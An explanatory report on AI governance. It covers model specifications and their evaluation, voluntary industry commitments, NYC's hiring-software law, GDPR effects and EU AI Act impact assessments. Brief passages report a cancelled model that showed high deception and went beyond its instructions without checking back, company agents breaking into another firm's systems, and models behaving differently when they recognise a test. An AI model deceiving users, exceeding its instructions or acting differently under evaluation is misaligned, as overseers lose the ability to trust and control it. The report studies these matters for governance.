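AI developers now also write value statements for their models. Anthropic publishes one called Claude's constitution, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Both describe how a model should behave, for example when a user's request conflicts with someone else's safety. A developer can use such a document as an engineering input, a little like a product specification, by having one model grade another's answers against it and then training the second model to give highly graded answers more often.

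Smaller software teams do something similar when they write instructions for a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, in a project file. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines how often these files contain ethical statements, using Australia's eight voluntary AI principles to identify them. A team can use such a file to tell an agent to follow a principle such as privacy protection. Unlike training, this doesn't change the underlying model.

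Unlike staff, a model given one of these documents has no visa or promotion to lose, and a developer can test it far more thoroughly than a person. The 105 professionals in the ACM experiment gave 1,155 answers in total, but a developer could train two versions of a model, only one with a particular statement, and give each 5,000 varied prompts. Even if both versions followed the statement about half the time, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 percentage points instead of 19. The test would show whether the statement had changed the model's behaviour, which nobody has shown for staff.

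Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, noted that developers had pledged that their models would follow such guidelines, but that nobody had systematically checked. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the developer's document into separate statements about behaviour.
2. Generate prompts that should bring out each behaviour.
3. Have the developer's own model judge whether the answers comply.

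Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by the developer's own model. A pass is less informative than a failure because the two models may share a blind spot. If both treat marking down career breaks as neutral, the audit will record the answer as fair. In 2026, OpenAI released its own evaluations of adherence to the Model Spec, along with a dataset, so outsiders have something to check.

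A model that follows a rule in 98% of relevant conversations would still break it 20,000 times in a million. Even that adherence score may be too high, because the test prompts may be easier than real requests and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The document's rules can also contradict each other, and *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to find these contradictions automatically. An employee who notices that two rules conflict can ask a colleague what to do, but a model may resolve the conflict differently from one conversation to the next.

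These documents make a value testable, but the developer writes the rule, chooses the test and sets the pass mark. The documents also guide the model's answers, not the company's decisions. If a test shows that the model breaks a rule in 5% of cases, an employee still has to decide whether to delay the launch, with the same deadlines and career risks as before.

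## Do companies keep voluntary commitments, and do binding rules work better?

Companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, judging by what they promised in public and what they later disclosed, released or withdrew. This record is incomplete because decisions such as whether to delay a launch are usually made in private. Companies have also followed binding rules unevenly, especially where nobody checked compliance. No study seems to have compared voluntary commitments with binding rules for the same companies and the same practice.

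### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of flaws (*red-teaming*) and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

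Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team then discussed the rest.

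| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The paper reports an average score of 53%, although the company scores it lists average 52.5%. The six highest-scoring companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership may have helped them score higher, or companies that already did this work may have been keener to join.

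The lowest average, 17%, was for securing model weights. Eleven companies earned none of the three available points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each. One of the eleven, Meta, has less to secure because it gives away the weights of its Llama models. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no such models and could meet the indicators without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%.

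### What the scores leave out

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A company that does 80% of what it promised and publishes evidence for 60% of that scores 48%, while a company that does only half but documents all of it scores 50%.

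The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether companies kept their commitments. They promised to empower their trust and safety teams and to advance privacy, without saying what would count as doing so, so the researchers had to write the tests themselves more than a year after the companies signed. The original seven companies had also limited their commitments to models more powerful than GPT-4 and anything else then on the market. A company that never built such a model could score zero without breaking its commitments.

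Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, describes how little a company could do and still comply. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such schemes but excluded *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work, thought even a scheme with many exclusions arguably met the commitment.

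Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had changed a company's behavior. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the company promised the White House it would do such testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment and distinguish what they changed because of it from what they would have done anyway.

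Disclosure may also have worsened since the study's cut-off date. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scorecard that shares two authors with the White House study, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Its researchers changed the indicators and some of the companies in 2025, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

### Most companies have made no pledge to keep

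The White House study covers some of the world's most closely watched companies, while Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) also covers ordinary ones. Its data come from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and five regions, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. The first and last figures below are from Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*, and the other two are from a Thomson Reuters summary.

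| What the company has | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 44% |
| Training or reskilling for work with AI | 31% |
| A policy to limit AI's harm to workers | 14% |
| A public commitment to an AI governance framework | 10% |

The researchers analysed publicly available information, so the further claim in the Thomson Reuters summary that 72% of the companies "conduct no AI impact assessments" is too strong. The 72% would include a supermarket chain that tested its hiring tool without publishing the results.

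Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the first and last rows. A company that tells investors about its AI strategy could also mention a governance framework, and would normally want the credit. Committing to a framework requires almost nothing of a company, as Mittelstadt pointed out about ethics codes, yet nine in ten companies had not publicly done so. Most of those companies therefore have no voluntary commitment to keep.

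### Pledges that companies withdrew

A company can also end a pledge by deleting it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it removed the list. Two senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

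The pledge lasted almost seven years and may have cost Google some business. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost the contract anyway.

The reasons for the withdrawal are no clearer. Google's executives may have changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rivals were selling AI to the military, and a new American administration had taken office two weeks earlier. Any of these could have been enough to prompt the decision, and an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

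OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework includes a clause that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI attached conditions, including a promise to announce any such change. The clause still makes the voluntary commitment less reliable, because one company's safety standard can depend on its least careful competitor. A law that binds all of them removes this reason for lowering standards, at least in the market where it applies.

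Legislators can also retreat, as they did when they postponed the AI Act's rules for hiring through the Digital Omnibus. But that required a published proposal and votes in two institutions, while Google could change its web page without anyone's permission. The Omnibus took about eight months, which gave opponents time to lobby against it.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Some companies have held back products under their own standards. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model would have gone into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone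 beyond its instructions without checking back.

OpenAI had already slowed the release of an earlier model that summer. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in the first Astra model and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model did reach the critical level and describes stronger protections against misuse. The company's standard changed the conditions of this release and probably its date. The standard had a larger effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers never received, although OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

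The cancellation is better evidence for voluntary standards than a published principle is, because it cost OpenAI something. But the company had several other reasons to be careful:

- **The Hugging Face attack.** OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems in July.
- **Politics.** Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, just over a week before OpenAI announced that it would, according to TechSpot.
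- **Investors.** Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. This could work either way, since investors dislike scandals and delays.
- **Customers.** A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product.
- **Law.** California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. The European Commission had also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August.

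The last reason makes it hard to call the decision purely voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had published a document explaining how its safety practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. A company that has told two regulators how it handles dangerous models takes a legal risk if it then acts differently.

Anthropic provides a rough comparison. It faced the same laws and was also planning to list on the stock market, but in August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Since the legal pressure was similar, internal differences probably contributed to the two companies' different decisions. These could have been differences in their standards, their leaders or their models' test results.

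Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection is strong because a company under more commercial pressure might have released the same model. The AI Act wouldn't have changed who decided, though, because it doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. The Commission could have restricted GPT-6.1 Astra only once OpenAI had decided to launch it.

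### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has had binding rules on hiring software for longer than the EU. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that score or rank candidates for a job or promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose CV screener selects women at 0.70 times the rate of men complies by publishing that number, although the employer could still lose a discrimination case.

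For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 had to comply. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether the law covers them. If the law covered 20% of the 391, the 18 reports would mean that 23% of those employers complied. If it covered 60%, the compliance rate would be 8%. The study calls a case "null compliance" when a missing report could mean either that the employer broke the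 law or that the law didn't apply.

Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the American four-fifths rule. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, or to keep the audit private, since a rejected applicant could use it in court. The published reports therefore can't show whether discrimination in hiring has fallen.

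### What happened when nobody inspected

New York relied on complaints to find violations, although job seekers seldom know enough to complain. The study's researchers knew of no complaint to the city's enforcement agency when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

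- Of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency responsible.
- The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential ones.
- Its reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

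The agency accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why an employer might ignore such a law. Let C be the price of an audit and L the expected cost of lawsuits that a bad published result could bring. If q is the probability that the city imposes a fine and F is the fine, an employer that cares only about money will comply when

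C + L < q × F.

The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If an audit costs $20,000 and the employer expects a good result, so that L is zero, complying is cheaper once q exceeds 3.7%. If the employer expects a bad result and puts L at $100,000, q has to exceed 22%. Employers with the most biased tools therefore have the weakest financial incentive to comply, and in a city that receives no complaints, q is close to zero for all employers. Many employers obey laws for other reasons, such as their reputation, but a higher fine does little to make the others comply if nobody checks for violations.

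The AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. It places most duties on the provider, who has the training data, while New York places them on employers, most of whom lease their software. Providers must also register even the recruitment tools they consider exempt, which gives inspectors a list of tools to check, and authorities can investigate without waiting for a complaint. But an understaffed authority could accept providers' self-assessments as readily as New York's agency accepted employers' audits.

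### What changed after the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR for much longer than any AI law. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and companies changed their products quickly.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half afterwards. Some of the apps that left probably collected data they shouldn't have had, while others may have been harmless products whose makers couldn't afford a lawyer. Because the study mainly compares the same store before and after the law, other changes at the time could also have contributed.

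Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used a stronger design. They compared European companies with similar American ones before and after May 2018, using records from a cloud provider. Two years later, the European companies stored 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend. An event that affected companies on both continents can't explain that difference.

Not every change lasted. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising trackers, by 15% for EU users in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018, use had returned to its earlier level. One plausible reason is that website owners expected strict enforcement and then saw little of it.

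Formal compliance could also be poor even where ordinary users could have spotted the problem. In a 2020 study, Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions they derived from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. Most of the sites had installed a pop-up, which cost little, but left out features that would have reduced the data they could collect.

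The GDPR is still the best evidence that a binding rule can change what companies build, because the changes were large and some researchers had a comparison group. It is weaker evidence that people's privacy improved. Storing 26% less data probably lowers the risk of a leak, but these studies didn't measure leaks.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have also delayed AI products in the EU or changed them for European users. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The cause is fairly clear in this case, because the authority had asked for these changes.

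Apple's AI features allow an unusually good comparison between products that a binding law covers and products it doesn't. Apple launched the features in October 2024 but kept them off iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That law covers the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not Macs, and Mac owners in the EU could use the features from October. Since the company, region and software were much the same, the main difference was whether the law applied. However, Apple was also fighting the Commission over the law and may have delayed the features partly as a protest.

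Neither case involved the AI Act. A delay also doesn't show that a law works. If a product arrives five months late and the company fixed nothing in the meantime, Europeans have lost five months of use and gained no protection. The Italian case is better evidence of a benefit because users got a form and an age check they hadn't had before.

### Have the Act's prohibitions been enforced?

The AI Act's first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2025. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced such a fine.

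There may have been no fines because companies dropped the prohibited practices or never used them in Europe. Some member states were also late in setting up the authorities that should look for violations. Several prohibitions concern police forces and other public bodies, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The absence of fines is therefore compatible with either full compliance or a lack of inspection, and a missing audit report in New York is similarly ambiguous.

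The ban on emotion recognition at work shows how hard it is to tell what a prohibition has changed. HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews to employers, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Microsoft withdrew its general emotion-recognition tool in 2022 under its own Responsible AI Standard. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act didn't contain the ban, so neither company was simply obeying the law early.

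Those decisions were also made under some outside pressure. A privacy group had complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said facial analysis added little to its predictions, and if so, it gave up a feature of little value. The prohibition matters most for companies that find emotion recognition profitable and don't mind criticism. No one has published a list of such companies, so researchers can't easily count how many stopped in February 2025.

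Data protection authorities have more experience with another practice on the list, scraping photos from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Between 2022 and 2024, those in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million for this under the GDPR. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. The Act's higher fines won't help much against a company like this unless European authorities can reach its money or its managers.

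### Comparing like with like

The two main studies measure different things, so their results can't show whether pledges work better than laws. One measured the share of White House indicators that AI companies met, which was 53%, and the other measured the share of New York employers that published an audit, which was only 5%. The AI companies had also chosen to sign, and many earned points for things they already did or didn't need to do. The New York figure includes employers that may never have used hiring software.

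A fair comparison would follow one practice, such as testing a hiring tool for differences between men and women. Suppose that 30% of providers in the EU do this before the Act's rules for hiring take effect and 50% do it afterwards. The 20-point rise might come from the law, but also from cheaper software or a scandal in the news. If similar providers that sell only outside the EU go from 30% to 42% over the same period, the estimated effect of the law is

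(50 − 30) − (42 − 30) = 8 percentage points.

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*, and the study of data storage after the GDPR used it. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The assumption would fail if the providers outside Europe copied the Act's methods because their customers had come to expect them. The true effect would then be larger than eight points.

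Researchers could use the same method for a voluntary framework by comparing companies that sign with similar ones that don't. Selection bias is a bigger problem there, because companies that choose to sign are probably more careful to begin with. A government could reduce this bias by inviting a random half of interested companies to join in the first year and the rest in the second.

The Act's exemption for older systems creates another possible test. If hiring tools launched just after the December 2027 deadline treated men and women more equally than those launched just before it, the law might be the cause. But providers with poor tools have the most reason to launch before the deadline, so the two groups would differ even if the law had no effect.

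Researchers would also have to measure results without relying on what companies publish. For hiring tools, they could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, or only in a career break, and count how often the software prefers each version. They would need to start well before the law applies in December 2027, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards how a tool scored applicants before then.

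## Can one organisation follow the Act and the voluntary principles at once?

Whether the same decisions can satisfy both the AI Act and an organisation's voluntary commitments depends on the value involved. On some values, the Act and the OECD and UNESCO principles require much the same thing. On others, the principles go further, and in a few cases the Act permits something that UNESCO rejects.

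| Value | OECD or UNESCO principles | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Systems should be traceable | Logs for high-risk systems | Same |
| Robustness and security | Prevent failures and attacks | Article 15, for high-risk systems | Same |
| Human oversight | People keep ultimate responsibility | Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk systems | Largely the same |
| Explanation | Reasons, and a person who can correct the decision | Explanation of certain high-risk decisions | Principles go further |
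| Environment | Reduce AI's carbon footprint | Mostly voluntary | Principles go further |
| Low-risk systems | All principles apply | Few duties | Principles go further |
| Effects on society | Include culture, peace and inequality | Mainly health, safety and rights | Principles go further |
| Social scoring | Should not happen | Prohibited under certain conditions | Act permits more |
| Mass surveillance | Should not happen | Some biometric practices prohibited | Act permits more |

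Where the Act and the voluntary principles overlap, the Act is usually more exact. In the amended version reproduced by Osborne Clarke, deployers of high-risk systems must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers must still judge what period is appropriate. If people have a year to appeal against a decision, deleting the logs after six months destroys evidence they may need, so that period would be hard to justify as appropriate.

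Where the principles go further, an organisation can follow both by doing more than the law requires. UNESCO expects everyone involved in AI to reduce its environmental impact. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy use but not to reduce it. UNESCO also worries that AI could concentrate the supply of cultural content in a few hands. If a streaming service's recommendations slowly push out songs in Breton, they may not violate any listener's rights, so the Act does little to address this.

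### What the Act permits and UNESCO rejects

UNESCO's Recommendation states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It doesn't define either term or list any exceptions. The Act is more precise and therefore narrower.

Article 5 prohibits a social score only if it evaluates people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and harms them. The harm must either be in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. A housing office that refuses someone a flat because they returned library books late would probably break this rule. A car insurer that charges more for harsh braking probably wouldn't, because the data and the price both concern driving.

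Whether UNESCO would object to the insurer depends on what "social scoring" means. The insurer should stop if the term covers any lasting score of a person's behaviour, but can continue if it means a government ranking citizens' general conduct. The texts may therefore differ less than their wording suggests, but nobody can tell how much they differ without a definition.

The difference over mass surveillance is clearer. The Act has no general prohibition on it. The police may not use real-time facial recognition in public places, except to:

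- search for missing people or victims of certain crimes, such as abduction
- prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack
- find suspects in serious criminal cases

Each use needs authorisation from a court or independent authority, though in urgent cases the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for. To find one suspect in a station, the cameras have to scan everyone who passes, although supporters can reasonably call this targeted surveillance because the police are looking for a particular person. If 50,000 people pass each day and the false match rate is 0.1%, the system would wrongly flag about 50 of them.

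Because the Act excludes military and national security systems, an intelligence agency could use AI to analyse a whole population's phone records without coming under the Act. Other law still limits the agency. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only with strong safeguards. UNESCO's Recommendation has no exception for national security, although it covers only matters within UNESCO's mandate. UNESCO also opposes leaving life-and-death decisions to AI, which would rule out some autonomous weapons that the Act doesn't cover.

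These differences rarely force anyone to choose between the texts, because permission to do something isn't a duty to do it. The car insurer can drop its braking score and comply with both. An agency that must carry out surveillance under national law faces a harder choice, and only the legislature can remove that conflict.

### A tool for checking welfare claims

Most organisations will encounter the Act and the voluntary principles in less dramatic settings. For example, a hypothetical city authority pays benefits on 100,000 claims a year and believes that 2,000 are overpaid. It plans to buy an AI tool that scores each claim's risk of overpayment. Caseworkers would then check the 5,000 highest-scoring claims.

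Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The tool is therefore almost certainly high-risk, and the authority must complete the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires. The same duty applies to private companies that provide public services, and to deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses the recruitment firm's CV-sorting tool doesn't have to complete the assessment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this limited scope.

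The assessment has six parts:

1. how the authority will use the system
2. for how long and how often
3. whom the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template that follows this structure, with questions to guide deployers through each part. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

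UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a longer questionnaire for the same kind of project. It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. It begins with whether the project should go ahead, then covers safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and public awareness. It is voluntary, and UNESCO expects users to adapt it to their own country's rules.

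### One file for both assessments

The authority can keep one file based on the Commission's template, with UNESCO's additional questions added, but it can't send the regulator the UNESCO form instead of the template. The table shows where each question comes from.

| Part of the file | Example for the welfare tool | Article 27 | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and process | Scores claims for caseworkers to check | Yes | Yes |
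| Period and frequency of use | Every night for two years | Yes | Breadth of use only |
| Alternatives to AI | Compare claims with payroll records | No | Yes |
| Possible misuse by others | Housing office asks for the scores | No | Yes |
| People affected | Claimants, especially those with irregular incomes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for consulting them | Claimants' panel before the tender | Optional | Yes |
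| Diversity of the project team | No member has ever claimed benefits | No | Yes |
| Risks of harm | Wrongly stopped payments | Yes | Yes |
| Expected benefits | Fewer overpayments | No | Yes |
| Human oversight | Caseworker reviews evidence before any cut | Yes | Yes |
| Response to harm | Quick appeal and back payment | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons to stop at once | Payments stop without review | Not specifically | Yes |
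| Environmental effects | Electricity use | No | Yes |
| Notice to the regulator | Completed template | Yes | No |
| Publication | Findings on a public website | Summary in an EU database | Full assessment, encouraged |

The most important addition is the question about alternatives. Suppose the authority could also compare claimed income with payroll records using a fixed rule, which would probably not count as AI under the Act. It tests both methods on last year's claims:

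| | AI tool | Payroll comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Overpayments found | 1,000 | 900 |
| Correct claims checked | 4,000 | 600 |

The AI tool finds 100 more overpayments, but it also leads to checks on 3,400 more people who did nothing wrong, or 34 for each extra overpayment. The authority might accept this if a check only means that a caseworker rereads the file, but if payments stop during the check, some of the 3,400 may be unable to pay their rent.

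The payroll comparison isn't automatically safe either. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula to average people's annual income and unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of them. A rule that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class may deserve the same assessment.

Article 27 doesn't require the authority to compare alternatives, but the GDPR comes close to requiring this. It requires a *data protection impact assessment* when data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from the Catalan data protection officers' network DPD en xarxa, combines this assessment and the Article 27 one in a single 64-page document. Since the Omnibus, deployers can copy or refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment in the Article 27 one. The authority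 could answer UNESCO's question about alternatives in the data protection assessment, then use the same analysis for Article 27 and UNESCO.

When an assessment happens matters as much as what it covers. Article 27 requires one before first use, but by then the authority may already have signed a contract and trained its staff. UNESCO recommends starting at the design stage, before procurement. An official who discovers the payroll comparison at that stage can still cancel the tender.

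### Consulting claimants

UNESCO's form includes a plan for involving the people a system will affect. The authority should decide whom to involve, how much influence they will have and how it will take their views into account. UNESCO specifically mentions those with the least power over the project. A claimants' panel might point out that seasonal workers' incomes vary from month to month, which the tool could mistake for fraud.

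The Act is weaker on consultation. According to Recital 96, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. An authority that consulted nobody could still complete all six parts of the assessment. In a policy brief, CECU (2025) recommends involving people from the start, publishing the results and allowing an assessment to halt a deployment.

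### When the UNESCO form conflicts with data protection

EU law limits how fully the authority can follow one part of UNESCO's form. UNESCO recommends testing for bias across many characteristics, including religion, political opinion, ethnic origin and disability, and across combinations of them. EU law treats most of these as sensitive data, which the authority may use to look for bias only under the strict conditions of Article 4a.

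The authority could probably justify testing for bias by ethnic origin. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used nationality to select claims for scrutiny and wrongly made thousands of families repay large sums. Asking claimants how they vote would be much harder to justify. The authority probably has no such records, and collecting them could do more harm than the bias it was looking for.

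The organisation should therefore write that it didn't test for political bias, and explain why. This is consistent with UNESCO's instructions, since UNESCO accepts that the form must fit local law. UNESCO also recognises that transparency and privacy can conflict, and recommends using proportionality to resolve such conflicts. An organisation can depart from a voluntary framework to comply with the law without making the framework meaningless, as long as it gives its reasons.

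### Rating harms without hiding them

The authority also needs a way to decide which harms matter most. UNESCO's form has separate ratings for how grave a harm is, whom it affects and for how long, whether anyone can repair it, and how likely it is. The Act defines risk more simply, as probability combined with severity. UNESCO's ratings fit that definition if the authority treats gravity, reach and repairability as parts of severity.

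Combining the ratings into a single number can hide a serious problem. Suppose the authority uses a scale from 1 to 4 and rates the risk to privacy as 2, to non-discrimination as 4, to good administration as 1 and to an effective remedy as 1. The average is 2, which looks moderate even though the tool may discriminate severely.

A Commission method for EU-funded researchers avoids this. It uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Catalonia's data protection authority has also released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Such software can keep the ratings consistent, but a person still has to decide whether a harm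 such as losing a month's rent is "severe".

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A bidder might offer the authority an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its tool is responsible. This international management standard, published in December 2023, covers policies, responsibilities, risk management and internal audits. It also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect people and society.

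The certificate shows that an outside auditor found the company's management system met the standard, within a stated scope. It doesn't show that the welfare tool is accurate or treats claimants fairly. It also doesn't replace the conformity assessment or bring a presumption of conformity, because the Official Journal doesn't list the standard under the Act. The listed standard for quality management is EN 18286. The certificate can't replace the authority's Article 27 assessment either, because the supplier doesn't run the authority's appeals office.

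The certificate can still be useful if the authority asks for the documents behind it:

- **The scope.** The certificate might cover the supplier's chatbot division but not the team that built the welfare tool.
- **The statement of applicability.** This lists which of the standard's controls the supplier uses, and why it left out the others.
- **The impact assessment for this tool.** Under Article 27(2), a deployer may in similar cases rely on an assessment that the provider has already made.

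A supplier that can produce the third document may save the authority several days of work. Without that document, the supplier has probably given the authority little useful information.

### Due diligence beyond a single system

The OECD has its own method for putting responsible conduct into practice. Its general due diligence guidance, published in 2018, applies to business of all kinds. Companies should:

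1. build responsible conduct into their policies and management
2. identify actual and possible harms in their operations and supply chains
3. stop, prevent or reduce those harms
4. track the results
5. communicate what they did
6. provide or support a remedy where appropriate

The approach is related to the assessment in Article 27. ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, traces the logic of that assessment to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which also influenced the OECD guidance. But due diligence covers a whole business continuously, while Article 27 covers one deployer's use of one system. The welfare authority's assessment would mostly fall under the second and third steps.

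The guidance therefore adds most on the supplier's side. If the supplier paid workers abroad to label training data, due diligence would cover their pay and working conditions. The Article 27 assessment wouldn't, because it covers only people affected by the authority's use of the tool. The authority could ask about this in its tender, as long as the question concerns work on the tool it is buying.

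Due diligence also has a complaints procedure, though a weak one. Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must set up *National Contact Points*, which hear complaints and offer mediation. These contact points can publish a finding against a company but can't fine it. For an unfairly treated data worker, this may still be more useful than a principle with no complaints procedure.

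### What Article 95 codes are for

The Act provides for voluntary commitments that go beyond its requirements. Article 95, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Codes of conduct and guidelines*, requires the AI Office and member states to encourage two kinds of voluntary code. One applies some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems not classed as high-risk. The other can cover any AI system, and may include environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design, and the protection of vulnerable people.

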